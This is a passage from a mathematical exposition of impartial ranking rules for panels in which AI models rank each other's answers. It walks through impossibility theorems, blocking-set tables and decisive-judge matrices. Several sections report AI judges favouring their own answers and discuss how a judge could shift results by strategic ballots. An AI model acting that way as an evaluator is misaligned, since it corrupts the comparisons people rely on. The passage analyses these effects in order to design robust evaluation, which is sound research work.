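The Kemeny ranking is D, A, B, C, which orders four pairs differently from judge 4's true ranking. If judge 4 swaps B and C on its ballot, the Kemeny ranking becomes C, D, A, B, which orders only three pairs differently from judge 4's true ranking.

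In Eberl and Lederer's impossibility theorem, treating all judges alike means *anonymity*, which requires that exchanging two judges' ballots does not change the output. The theorem covers five or more alternatives when the number of judges is even, and four alternatives when the number of judges is a multiple of four. In a peer panel, the models are both the judges and the alternatives, so the theorem applies to every even panel of four or more models, including one of twelve.

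The results are less clear for panels with an odd number of judges. With five or more alternatives, the impossibility holds if the rule must follow any opinion shared by all but one of the judges. But with four alternatives and three or five judges, Eberl and Lederer found rules that satisfy strategyproofness, unanimity and anonymity.

Eberl and Lederer proved the central cases by computer. For two judges and five alternatives, there are 14,400 profiles with up to 120 possible outputs each. They turned the conditions into a formula with about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that it has no solution. They then extended the result to larger cases by adding alternatives at the bottom of every ballot and by duplicating the judges. A human-readable proof of the two-judge case takes more than 20 pages and uses strategyproofness over 3,000 times. To make the theorem easier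 to trust, they also checked all of it with the proof checker Isabelle and published that proof in January 2026.

An impartial rule that uses the ballots at all must take account of who submitted them, so it cannot be anonymous. Suppose a rule is both impartial and anonymous, and a judge other than model A changes its ballot from $r$ to $r'$. The same ballots would result if A swapped ballots with that judge, changed $r$ to $r'$, and swapped back. The swaps don't change the output because the rule is anonymous, and A's change doesn't affect A's position because the rule is impartial. A's position therefore doesn't depend on anyone's ballot. The same is true of every other model, so the rule ignores the ballots.

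A rule can be both impartial and strategyproof if it is not anonymous. For example, a rule can always rank model A first and order the other models as A's ballot does. The other judges have no influence, and A gets the ranking closest to its own among those that put A first.

### Can an impartial rule be monotone and produce every ranking?

In 1950, Arrow proved an earlier version of his theorem using monotonicity and non-imposition instead of unanimity. These two conditions imply unanimity when combined with independence, but not on their own. The proof that impartiality and unanimity are incompatible therefore does not settle whether an impartial rule can satisfy monotonicity and non-imposition.

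Holzman and Moulin asked this question in 2011. In 2023 Cembrano and colleagues still had no answer and called the problem "likely difficult". For two, three or four models the answer is no, because non-imposition is already impossible, but for five or more it is unknown. The translation used above for four models does not help, because a model that moves up on the original ballot might move down on the translated one.

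One obstacle is the number of rankings the rule must be able to produce. Cembrano and colleagues' monotone rules take a single yes-or-no answer from each ballot, so twelve judges can produce at most $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ outputs, while twelve models have about 479 million possible rankings. To produce every ranking, a rule that sorted each judge's ballots into the same number of categories would need at least six categories per judge. Each additional category creates more possible ballot changes, and the rule must avoid moving a model the wrong way in response to any of them.

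A computer could still prove the combination impossible for five models by finding a small set of profiles on which no rule can meet all the guarantees, as happened with weak unanimity for four. Proving it possible would be harder, because a rule for five models has to work on all $120^5$ profiles, or about 25 billion.

The question appears to be still open. With five or more models, a designer can have a monotone rule that lets every model reach every position, or a rule that returns any unanimous ranking, but no known rule does both. The same three researchers have since worked on choosing winners instead of ranking everyone. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) studies how much an impartial selection rule can gain from a prediction of who will receive the most nominations.

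## A monotone rule built from one comparison per judge

Cembrano and colleagues built an impartial, monotone rule for four or more models. The rule assigns each judge one rival, and the result depends only on whether each judge ranks its assigned rival above itself.

### One bit from each ballot

Write $r_i$ for the rival assigned to judge $i$. The judge's bit $b_i$ is 1 if its ballot places $r_i$ above $i$, and 0 if it places $i$ above $r_i$. A panel of $n$ judges therefore produces one of $2^n$ patterns of bits, and a table fixed in advance gives a ranking for each pattern. The table has to meet three conditions:

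1. Changing $b_i$ never changes the position of model $i$.
2. Every model appears in every position somewhere in the table.
3. Changing $b_i$ from 0 to 1 never moves the rival $r_i$ down.

The first condition gives impartiality and the second gives individual full rank. The third is enough for monotonicity because each judge compares its rival with itself. Suppose some model moves up on judge $i$'s ballot while the order of the others stays the same:

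- If it is the rival, the bit either stays the same or changes from 0 to 1, and the third condition keeps the rival from dropping.
- If it is model $i$ itself, the bit may change from 1 to 0, but model $i$ keeps its position because the rule is impartial.
- If it is any other model, the bit and the output stay the same.

### Default positions and blocking sets

For five or more models, Cembrano and colleagues build the table from *blocking sets*. Each model has a default position equal to its number, so model 3's default is third place. Each judge's bit blocks certain non-default positions for each of the other models. The blocking set $S_{ij}^b$ lists the positions judge $i$ blocks for model $j$ when judge $i$'s bit is $b$.

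A model takes the one non-default position that no other judge blocks for it. If the other judges block every non-default position, the model takes its default position. This calculation never uses the model's own bit, so the rule is impartial.

A judge never blocks its own default position for anyone. Every other non-default position is blocked by exactly one of the judge's two bits. Blocking is also symmetric, so a judge that blocks position 4 for model 1 also blocks position 1 for model 4. We can therefore describe a bit by the swaps it blocks, and the output is always the default order with some separate pairs of models swapped.

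The table below gives the paper's six-model example in this form, renumbered to start from 1. Each judge's rival is the next model, except that judge 6's rival is model 1. The entry 3–4 means a swap of models 3 and 4.

| Judge | Rival | Swaps blocked by bit 0 | Swaps blocked by bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3–4, 3–6, 4–5 | 2–3, 2–4, 2–5, 2–6, 3–5, 4–6, 5–6 |
| 2 | 3 | 1–3, 1–5, 4–6 | 1–4, 1–6, 3–4, 3–5, 3–6, 4–5, 5–6 |
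| 3 | 4 | 1–4, 2–4, 2–6 | 1–2, 1–5, 1–6, 2–5, 4–5, 4–6, 5–6 |
| 4 | 5 | 1–5, 1–6, 2–5, 3–5 | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–6, 3–6, 5–6 |
| 5 | 6 | 1–2, 1–4, 1–6, 2–6, 3–6, 4–6 | 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2–3, 2–5, 3–4 | 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 1–5, 2–4, 3–5, 4–5 |

The entries for each judge's rival follow a pattern that makes the rule monotone. Bit 0 blocks every position above the rival's default and bit 1 blocks every position below it, except that a judge cannot block its own default position. For example, judge 4's rival is model 5. Bit 0 blocks positions 1, 2 and 3 for model 5, and bit 1 blocks position 6. Changing a judge's bit from 0 to 1 therefore moves the rival from its default or lower to its default or higher, unless the rival is in the judge's default position, where it stays. One sentence in the paper reverses the two bits, but the paper's formula and table agree with the version here.

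### The six-model example

Suppose the bits are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. Judges 3, 4 and 5 rank their rivals above themselves, and the other three judges don't. Model 1's position depends on the bits of the other five judges:

| Judge | Bit | Positions blocked for model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3, 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | None |

Together, they block positions 2, 3, 5 and 6, so model 1 takes position 4. The same calculation puts model 4 in position 1, model 3 in position 5 and model 5 in position 3. Models 2 and 6 take their defaults because no other position is open to them. The output is 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, 6.

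Now suppose judge 2 instead ranks its rival, model 3, above itself. Its bit becomes 1, which blocks both open swaps, 1–4 and 3–5. No other swap opens, so the output is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Model 3 has risen from fifth to third, which monotonicity allows. Model 2 is still second, as impartiality requires.

The change also moves model 1 from fourth to first and model 4 from first to fourth, although judge 2 may not have changed its assessment of either. None of the three conditions prevents such side effects.

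### Why two models never get the same position

The rule produces a proper ranking as long as no model ever has two non-default positions open. If models 1 and 2 both ended up in position 3, the swaps 1–3 and 2–3 would both be open, so model 3 would have both position 1 and position 2 open, which the condition rules out. A model also cannot move into a position whose default holder stays there. If model 1 took position 3, the swap 1–3 would be open, so model 3 would have moved to position 1.

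To ensure that model $k$ never has both positions $j$ and $l$ open, the table needs a judge other than $j$, $k$ and $l$ that blocks the swap $j$–$k$ with one bit and the swap $k$–$l$ with the other, so that one of the two positions is blocked whichever bit the judge sends. In the six-model table, for example, judge 5 keeps positions 2 and 3 from both being open to model 1, because its bit 0 blocks the swap 1–2 and its bit 1 blocks the swap 1–3.

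Cembrano and colleagues turn this requirement into a problem about a *multigraph*, a network in which several lines can join the same two points. Each model is a point, and each judge has a colour. A line in judge $i$'s colour joins models $j$ and $k$ if judge $i$'s bit 0 blocks their swap. The multigraph for six models has 22 lines, one for each entry in the "bit 0" column above. The requirement is that for any two pairs $j$–$k$ and $k$–$l$, some judge other than $j$, $k$ and $l$ has a line joining exactly one of the pairs.

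### Finding a table for larger panels

For 11 or more models, Cembrano and colleagues prove that a suitable multigraph exists by drawing one at random. They first fix the lines that monotonicity requires. In each judge's colour, lines must join the judge's rival to every lower-numbered model except the judge, and to no higher-numbered model. They then flip a coin to decide whether to include each of the other possible lines.

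The draw fails if, for some pairs $j$–$k$ and $k$–$l$, every outside judge has lines on both pairs or on neither. One of the $n-3$ outside judges may have model $k$ as its rival, in which case monotonicity has fixed both of its lines. Each of the others has a line on exactly one of the two pairs with probability $1/2$, so these two pairs make the draw fail with probability at most $1/2^{n-4}$.

With 11 models, there are 495 ways to choose the two pairs, and each fails with a probability of at most 1/128. These bounds add up to about 3.9, which is too large to guarantee that some draw avoids every failure. The sum falls below 1 only with 15 or more models.

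The *Lovász local lemma* covers panels of 11 to 14 models as well. It says that a random draw has some chance of avoiding every failure if each failure is unlikely and depends on only a few of the others. If each has a probability of at most $p$ and depends on at most $d$ others, it is enough that

$$e\,p\,(d+1) \le 1,$$

where $e \approx 2.718$. Here, two failures are independent unless they involve a common pair of models, so each depends on at most $4n-10$ others. For 11 models, the left side is $35e/128$, or about 0.74. For ten models, it is about 1.32, and the lemma no longer applies. Cembrano and colleagues therefore give explicit multigraphs for five to ten models.

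The lemma shows that a suitable multigraph exists but doesn't provide a way to find one. A designer can use a simple algorithm by Robin Moser and Gábor Tardos, which flips all the coins, looks for a failure, flips only the coins involved in it again, and repeats until there are no failures left. *Deterministic Algorithms for the Lovász Local Lemma* (Chandrasekaran, Goyal and Haeupler, 2009) removes the randomness from this method by choosing the coin values one at a time so that the algorithm is certain to finish quickly.

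The method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues needs the lemma's condition to hold with some margin, and Cembrano and colleagues show that it does for 11 or more models. The method therefore finds a table in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the panel's size. With the small margin that Cembrano and colleagues use, however, the method's general bound has an exponent above 200. The random method is more practical, and a designer needs to run it only once for each panel size.

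### The separate table for four models

The swap method cannot work with four models. For any three models, only one judge is left outside. For every two swaps among the three models, that judge would have to block one with bit 0 and the other with bit 1. But there are three swaps and only two bit values, so at least two swaps must share a value.

Cembrano and colleagues therefore use a separate table. Judges 1 and 3 compare themselves with model 2, and judges 2 and 4 compare themselves with model 1. The paper shows the full table as a diagram, and these are its 16 rankings with the models numbered from 1:

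| Bits of judges 1 and 2 | Judges 3 and 4: 0, 0 | Judges 3 and 4: 0, 1 | Judges 3 and 4: 1, 0 | Judges 3 and 4: 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 4, 1, 3, 2 |
| 1, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |

Comparing the first row with the third, and the second with the fourth, shows that the rule is impartial for judge 1. In each pair, only judge 1's bit changes, and model 1 stays in the same position in every column. Model 2, judge 1's rival, either stays where it was or moves up.

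Every model can appear in any of the four positions, but models 3 and 4 cannot improve their positions by writing better answers. Judge 3 is the only judge whose bit depends on its opinion of model 3, and that bit cannot change model 3's position. The same is true of judge 4 and model 4. The positions of models 3 and 4 depend entirely on how other judges compare themselves with models 1 and 2.

### How little the ballots affect the ranking

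In the six-model rule, each model is the rival of exactly one judge, so only that judge's opinion of the model can affect its position. If model 3 writes a much better answer and rises on every ballot, only judge 2's bit can move it up. If judge 2 already ranked model 3 above itself, model 3 gains nothing.

The rule's output can also differ from a ranking that every judge submits. Suppose all six judges submit the ballot 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Judges 1 to 5 each rank their rival above themselves and judge 6 doesn't, so the bits are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. These bits block every swap, and the output is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the reverse of the unanimous ranking. If all six submit 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 instead, the output is 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5. Both outputs violate weak unanimity.

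Across all 64 bit patterns, the six-model rule produces only 30 of the 720 possible rankings, and 19 patterns give the default order.

With larger panels, the ranking depends even less on the ballots. With twelve models, two models swap places only if all ten other judges leave that swap open, and each judge does so for only one of its bit's two values. Each swap therefore happens in 4 of the 4,096 patterns. There are 66 possible swaps, so at most 264 patterns, or about 6%, change the default order.

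The designer's numbering of the models therefore influences most results far more than the judges do. If the designer numbers the models at random, the ranking will be mostly random, and if the numbers follow an existing benchmark, the ranking will mostly repeat it.

### What happens when judges prefer themselves

If every judge ranks itself first, every bit is 0. The six-model rule then returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, and the four-model rule returns 3, 4, 2, 1, regardless of the answers or how each judge ranks the other models.

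The rule still satisfies impartiality, monotonicity and individual full rank, because the table has not changed. For each model and each position, some profile still puts the model in that position, even if the judges never submit that profile.

Unanimity would not help either. When every judge ranks itself first, any two models disagree about which of them is better, so the judges never all agree about a pair.

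The ranking collapses if each judge ranks itself above its one assigned rival, even if no judge ranks itself first. In the six-model rule, judges that all agreed on one ranking could not produce this pattern, because that ranking would have to place model 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and so on around to 6 above 1. All zeros are therefore a sign that the judges disagree, and self-preference is one possible cause.

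Real judges vary in how much they favour themselves, but even partial self-preference loses information. A judge that always ranks itself above its rival always sends 0, which halves the number of patterns the panel can produce. If three of the six judges do this, only eight patterns remain.

Leaving out self-evaluations does not solve the problem, because the bit depends on where the judge places itself. A system that discards self-scores, such as Agents-as-Peers, would have no bits for the rule to use.

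### Comparing two other models instead

A designer could avoid the collapse by having each judge $i$ compare two other models, $a$ and $b$, and setting the judge's bit to 1 if it ranks $a$ above $b$. The same table of rankings still gives impartiality, because it never uses a model's own bit to set that model's position. It also gives individual full rank, because the judges can produce every pattern of bits.

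Monotonicity may fail, though. In the six-model example, suppose judge 2's bit shows whether it ranks model 3 above model 1, and the bits are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. The output is the default order, with model 1 first. If judge 2 now moves model 1 above model 3, judge 2's bit becomes 0 and the output becomes 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, 6, so model 1 drops from first to fourth because a judge ranked it higher.

The original rule avoids this because each judge compares another model with itself, and a judge's bit cannot change its own position. If the judge compares two other models, $a$ and $b$, the table must also ensure that changing the bit from 1 to 0 never moves $b$ down. The blocking sets can guarantee this by treating $b$ in the opposite way from $a$, so that bit 0 blocks the positions below $b$'s default and bit 1 blocks those above it. These requirements never conflict, even for the swap of $a$ and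 $b$.

The local lemma shows that such tables exist for 13 or more models. Suppose each judge compares the next two models after itself. For any two pairs $j$–$k$ and $k$–$l$, up to three outside judges may have both lines fixed, instead of one. The failure probability is then at most $1/2^{n-6}$, and for 13 models the left side of the lemma's condition is $43e/128$, or about 0.91. Smaller panels would need an explicit table or a different proof.

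This version is impartial and monotone, lets every model reach every position, and does not collapse when all the judges rank themselves first. But the ballots still have very little influence. With 13 models, at most 312 of the 8,192 patterns, or about 4%, change the default order.

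## A rule that returns a unanimous ranking

The one-comparison rule can reverse a ranking that every judge submits. For five or more models, Cembrano and colleagues built another impartial rule that returns the judges' ranking whenever they all submit the same one, so it satisfies weak unanimity. But this rule isn't monotone, and it uses only three of the ballots.

### Three decisive judges

Before seeing any ballots, the designer picks three models as *decisive judges*. The rule uses only their ballots. Each judge's position is determined by the other two judges' ballots, and every other model's position is determined by all three.

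The rule is impartial because it never uses a decisive judge's ballot to place that judge, and the ballots of models that are not decisive judges have no effect.

Weak unanimity also requires that if B and C submit the same ballot, A takes the place that ballot gives it. The rule can't first check whether A's ballot matches, because A's ballot must not affect A's position. If all three decisive ballots match, the remaining models must also take their places from the shared ballot.

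The hard part is giving each model a different position. Suppose the rule gave A its place on C's ballot, B its place on A's ballot, and C its place on B's ballot. This rule would be impartial and would return any unanimous ranking. But if C ranked A first and A ranked B first, A and B would tie for first.

### The three matrices

Cembrano and colleagues write the rule as three matrices, one for each decisive model:

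| Matrix | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| A's position | B's ballot | C's ballot |
| B's position | C's ballot | A's ballot |
| C's position | A's ballot | B's ballot |

With five models, each matrix has 120 rows and 120 columns, one for each possible ballot. The diagonal holds the cases in which the two judges agree, so weak unanimity fixes its entries.

C's ballot affects both A's and B's positions, while B's ballot affects only A's and A's ballot affects only B's. Once C has submitted a ballot, any position A could still get can therefore occur together with any position B could still get. To prevent a collision between A and B, these two lists of positions must not overlap. In the matrices, the values in a column of A's matrix may not appear in the matching row of B's matrix. The same applies to B's columns and C's rows, and to C's columns and A's rows.

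Write $a_{pq}$ for A's position when B submits ballot $p$ and C submits ballot $q$, and define $b_{qr}$ and $c_{rp}$ in the same way, where $r$ is A's ballot. The conditions are

$$a_{pq} \ne b_{qr}, \qquad b_{qr} \ne c_{rp}, \qquad c_{rp} \ne a_{pq}$$

for all ballots $p$, $q$ and $r$.

### Using sets of positions to prevent collisions

To fill the matrices, Cembrano and colleagues use each decisive ballot to choose a set of positions. One of the other two decisive models must finish inside the set and the other must finish outside it. These are the sets for five models, with positions renumbered to start from 1:

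| Judge | Must finish inside | Must finish outside | Available sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | {1,2,4}, {1,3,5}, {2,5}, {3,4} |
| B | C | A | {1,2,5}, {1,3,4}, {2,3}, {4,5} |
| C | A | B | {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4}, {3,5} |

The chosen set must contain the place the judge gives the "inside" model but not the place it gives the "outside" model. If C ranks A second and B third, for example, the set is {2,4}. A and B then can't finish in the same place, because A finishes second or fourth and B doesn't. A's ballot separates B from C in the same way, and B's ballot separates C from A.

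The lists need two properties for this to work. One is that a suitable set must always exist, so for any two positions, each judge's list must include a set that contains the first but not the second. Holzman and Moulin call such a list a *separating family*.

Each model must also have a position available. A has to finish in a position that is in C's set but not in B's, which is impossible if B's set contains all of C's. So no set on C's list may be a subset of one on B's list. Similarly, no set on B's list may be a subset of one on A's, and no set on A's list may be a subset of one on C's.

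If B and C submit the same ballot, A's place on it is in C's set but not in B's, so the rule can give A that place.

### A five-by-five example

Five of the 120 ballots are enough to show the method. The last three columns give the set that results when A, B or C submits each ballot. If more than one set qualifies, the table uses the first on the judge's list.

| Ballot | Ranking | Submitted by A | Submitted by B | Submitted by C |
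|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | {1,2,4} | {2,3} | {1,4,5} |
| 2 | E, A, B, C, D | {1,3,5} | {1,3,4} | {2,4} |
| 3 | D, E, A, B, C | {1,2,4} | {1,2,5} | {1,2,3} |
| 4 | C, D, E, A, B | {2,5} | {1,2,5} | {2,4} |
| 5 | B, C, D, E, A | {1,3,5} | {2,3} | {3,5} |

Each entry in A's matrix is a position that is in C's set but not in B's. On the diagonal, that position is A's place on the shared ballot. Off the diagonal, if several positions are possible, the example uses the best one.

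| B's ballot | C submits 1 | C submits 2 | C submits 3 | C submits 4 | C submits 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

When C submits ballot 4, A can finish only second or fourth. The entries in the matching row of B's matrix are 1, 1, 1, 5 and 1, so A and B can't finish in the same position.

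Suppose A submits ballot 1, B submits ballot 2 and C submits ballot 4. The matrix puts A second. B's position must be in A's set {1,2,4} but not in C's set {2,4}, so B is first. C's position must be in B's set {1,3,4} but not in A's, so C is third. D and E fill the last two positions, and the output is B, A, C, D, E.

If A switches to ballot 4, its set becomes {2,5}. B drops to fifth, C rises to first, and A stays second, so the output becomes C, A, D, E, B.

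A program can find the three sets directly from the ballots without storing the full matrices, which would have about 479 million rows for twelve models.

### The earlier version for six or more models

In 2010, Moulin described a rule with three "leaders" in which each leader chose a set. A year later, Holzman and Moulin showed how to choose the sets from full ballots so that the rule satisfies weak unanimity. They required all the sets to be the same size and no set to appear on two lists. A set on one list then can't lie within a set on another, because two different sets of the same size can't contain one another.

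Their lists for six models use 18 of the 20 possible groups of three positions:

| Family | Sets |
|---|---|
| First | {1,2,3}, {2,3,4}, {3,4,5}, {4,5,6}, {1,5,6}, {1,2,6} |
| Second | {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {1,4,5}, {2,5,6}, {1,3,6} |
| Third | {1,2,5}, {2,3,6}, {1,3,4}, {2,4,5}, {3,5,6}, {1,4,6} |

With five positions, at most two such families exist. Cembrano and colleagues lowered the minimum to five models by mixing sets of two and three positions, which works as long as no set is contained in another in a way that leaves a model without a position. No impartial rule works for four models.

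For six models, Cembrano and colleagues use the same 18 sets as Holzman and Moulin. For larger panels, they continue the pattern with sets of three positions, starting from any position $k$ and counting from the last position back to the first:

- C's ballot chooses a set of the form $\{k, k+1, k+2\}$.
- A's ballot chooses a set of the form $\{k, k+2, k+3\}$.
- B's ballot chooses a set of the form $\{k, k+3, k+4\}$.

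The earlier version makes better use of the other ballots. Once the leaders have their positions, they jointly choose a fourth model and give it one of the free positions. Those four then place a fifth, and so on. Each model votes only after it has been placed, so its ballot can't affect its own position. With twelve models, this process can use ten ballots instead of three. To preserve weak unanimity, Holzman and Moulin require the voters to choose a model whose position they all agree on, if there is one, and place it there.

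### What the rule ignores

In Cembrano and colleagues' version with twelve models, nine ballots have no effect. The answers from those nine models hardly matter either, because the nine fill the free positions in the order the designer numbered them unless A, B and C submit identical ballots. In the five-model example, D finishes above E even if A, B and C all rank E first and D last, as long as their ballots differ elsewhere.

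A designer could fix this by ordering the remaining models by their Borda points on the three decisive ballots. The rule would still return a unanimous ranking, and it would stay impartial because the remaining models' ballots still wouldn't count.

A more serious problem is that the rule can place a decisive model near the top even when the two judges who place it nearly agree that it belongs at the bottom. Suppose that in a panel of twelve, C ranks B eleventh and A last, while B ranks A eleventh and C last. The only set for C's ballot that contains 12 but not 11 is {12,1,2}. B's ballot allows {12,3,4} or {9,12,1}, and both rule out twelfth place for A. A therefore finishes first or second, although B and C rank it eleventh and twelfth. If B and C had submitted identical ballots with A last, A would have finished last, but weak unanimity guarantees this only when ballots agree exactly.

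#### Giving every judge some influence

The rule violates *no dummy*, which requires that every judge be able to change the result for at least some combination of the other judges' ballots. Holzman and Moulin introduced this property in their work on prizes to exclude rules that avoid conflicts by appointing a default winner and ignoring that person's vote.

With six or more models, Cembrano and colleagues can satisfy no dummy as follows:

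1. Place all the models as before.
2. Find the highest-placed model that isn't a decisive judge. Call it D.
3. Take the next two non-decisive models in a fixed order, and use D's ballot to decide which of them finishes higher.

D's ballot doesn't affect D's own position, so the rule stays impartial. If every judge submits the same ranking, D's ballot leaves the other two in the agreed order, so the rule also satisfies weak unanimity. The method needs three non-decisive models, so it requires at least six models in total.

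The change gives most judges very little influence. Unless the decisive ballots are identical, the highest-placed non-decisive model is always the lowest-numbered one, so the others almost never get to use their vote. Ordering the remaining models by Borda points would let any of them take that place.

#### Choosing the decisive judges at random

Drawing the leaders at random restores equal treatment, and Holzman and Moulin point out that it also preserves impartiality and weak unanimity. In a panel of twelve, each model has a one-in-four chance of being decisive. The draw should also determine how the other models are numbered, since the numbering affects their order.

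The final ranking still depends on which three judges the draw selects. Averaging each model's position over many draws and sorting the models by their averages would use more ballots. But it would break impartiality because A's ballot could change a rival's average, as in the Borda rule without self-votes.

Moulin criticised his own construction because the leaders influence the other participants, who don't influence the leaders. He reported a more complicated impartial method that can produce every ranking and lets each participant influence everyone else's position. He left open whether this would work when participants submit rankings instead of abstract messages.

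### Why the rule is not monotone

Under the five-model rule, suppose B submits the ranking E, A, B, C, D, which gives the set {1,3,4}. C submits B, C, D, A, E. C ranks A fourth and B first, so C's set is {2,4}, and A finishes second.

C now moves A up to third, so C's ballot becomes B, C, A, D, E. The only set on C's list that contains 3 but not 1 is {3,5}. B's set rules out third place, which leaves fifth, so A drops from second to fifth because C ranked it higher. If B's set had been {4,5}, which B's ballot also allowed, A would still have dropped, to third.

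The sets keep models apart well, but they aren't monotone, meaning that they don't reliably move up and down with the ballots. When A rises from fourth to third on C's ballot, the new set no longer includes second place. Holzman and Moulin acknowledge that their version isn't monotone either.

### When judges put themselves first

Weak unanimity requires nothing of the rule when at least two judges rank themselves first, because their ballots differ. If every judge does so, no two ballots are the same, and the diagonals of the three matrices are never used.

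Unlike the one-comparison rule, this rule doesn't return the same ranking every time, because it still uses the places that judges give one another. But the result can depend heavily on arbitrary choices by the designer. Suppose all five judges agree on the order A, B, C, D, E, except that each moves itself to the top. The decisive ballots are:

| Judge | Ballot | Set |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D, E | {1,2,4} or {2,5} |
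| B | B, A, C, D, E | {1,3,4} |
| C | C, A, B, D, E | {2,4} |

If the designer uses {1,2,4} for A's ballot, the output is B, A, C, D, E, which is close to the judges' shared order. If the designer uses {2,5}, the output is C, A, D, E, B, with B last. Both versions are impartial and satisfy weak unanimity.

Real judges don't always rank their own answers first. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked all eight answers to 620 clinical questions, with the models' names hidden. Every judge favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. But the share of rival answers that a judge ranked below its own ranged from 18.8% for one judge to 99.4% for another.

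Even so, the ballots could rarely have been identical. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, and GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own above 93.7%. With seven rivals each, both models must have put themselves first on more than half of the questions. Exact agreement is also easily lost for other reasons. When Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria from the instructions, the judges' new rankings agreed with their old ones on 91.5% of pairs, but the full rankings matched only 16.1% of the time.

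A single judge can also break an agreement by how it ranks itself. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges scored nine models on 178 scientific tasks. Their rankings were very similar, with a Kendall's W of 0.955, where 1 means identical. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was both a judge and a contestant, ranked itself first, while the other two judges preferred Claude Opus 5.

### Filling in a judge's own place

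A designer might try to restore agreement by replacing each judge's opinion of itself with its peers' opinions. Each judge would rank only the other models, and the system would insert the judge in its own ballot at the average place its peers gave it, rounded to the nearest whole number. If the judges agreed about everyone else, their completed ballots could match.

However, this lets a judge affect its own position again. Suppose five models submit these ballots:

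| Judge | Ranking of the others |
|---|---|
| A | C, D, B, E |
| B | A, C, D, E |
| C | A, B, D, E |
| D | C, A, B, E |
| E | C, A, B, D |

1. C's places on its peers' ballots are 1, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.25. The system therefore inserts C first on its own ballot, making it C, A, B, D, E.
2. B's average is 2.75, so the system inserts B third, making its ballot A, C, B, D, E.
3. C's completed ballot gives the set {2,4} and B's gives {2,3}. A finishes fourth.

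A now swaps C and E on its ballot, putting C last. C's average becomes 2, and C's completed ballot becomes A, C, B, D, E. This is the same as B's completed ballot, so the rule must give A the place on which they agree, and A rises from fourth to first.

The rule still doesn't use A's ballot directly to place A, but it does use C's completed ballot, which A's ballot now affects. Filling the gaps only from D's and E's ballots would instead let D and E influence their own positions, because their ballots could change the positions of A, B and C, and therefore which positions are left for D and E.

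Putting every judge in the same fixed place on its own ballot, such as last, would keep the rule impartial. But then no two completed ballots could match, so weak unanimity would again place no constraint on the rule.

In 2010, Moulin asked whether an impartial rule could achieve unanimity when judges rank only one another. The method of choosing sets doesn't directly apply here. Suppose C ranks A second and B third among the other models. Depending on where C belongs, A could be second or third in the full ranking, and B could be third or fourth. C's set would have to include third place in case A belongs there, and exclude it in case B does.

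## Randomised rules that stay close to Borda or Kemeny

The deterministic rules above ignore most of what is on the judges' ballots. Kahng and colleagues started from an ordinary rule, such as Borda or Kemeny, and asked how closely a randomised impartial rule can approximate it. In all three of their algorithms, a random draw decides which judges place which models, and no judge helps to place itself. Two of the three split the judges into groups. Margalit and colleagues suggest rules of this kind as a next step if developers start training models to climb peer-ranked leaderboards.

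A randomised rule is impartial if a model's ballot cannot change its own probability of finishing in each position. Equivalently, whatever value the model places on finishing first, second and so on, its ballot cannot change its expected value.

### Measuring how close an imitation comes

The algorithms imitate *pairwise rules*, which need to know only what share of the judges puts each model above each other model. These shares form the *pairwise comparison matrix*. The ballots A, C, B; A, B, C; and B, C, A from the first Borda example give this one:

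| Share of judges who put... | above A | above B | above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/3 | – | 2/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |

A's row sums to 4/3, and multiplying by the three judges gives A's 4 Borda points. The Kemeny ranking also follows from the matrix, because the shares determine how many judges disagree with either order of a pair.

The most obvious measure of an imitation is how far it moves each model from its proper place. Let $f$ be the ordinary rule and $g$ the impartial one. Then $g$ has *forward error* $(\Delta_P, \Delta_F)$ if, with probability at least $1-\Delta_P$, every model $i$ satisfies

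$$\frac{\big|\mathrm{pos}_i(f(\sigma)) - \mathrm{pos}_i(g(\sigma))\big|}{n} < \Delta_F.$$

No impartial rule does well on this measure. Kahng and colleagues prove it with a profile in which all the models tie:

| Judge | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D | A | B | C |
| B | A | B | C | D |
| C | B | C | D | A |
| D | C | D | A | B |

Every model has 6 Borda points. If B swaps A and B on its ballot, B has 7 points and comes first. If B instead swaps B and C, B has 5 points and comes last. The same swaps also move B to first or last in a cycle of twelve models, where B's total is 67 or 65 points and most of the others have 66.

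Under an impartial rule, neither swap can change B's chances of finishing in each position. With twelve models, B finishes in the top six with probability at most one half, or in the bottom six with probability at most one half. In the first case, if B submits the ballot that puts it first under Borda, the rule still places it seventh or lower at least half the time. In the second case, if B submits the ballot that puts it last under Borda, the rule still places it sixth or higher at least half the time. Either way, B is at least six places from its Borda position with probability at least one half. For any number of models, no impartial rule can keep every model within a third of the list's length of its Borda position with a probability above one half.

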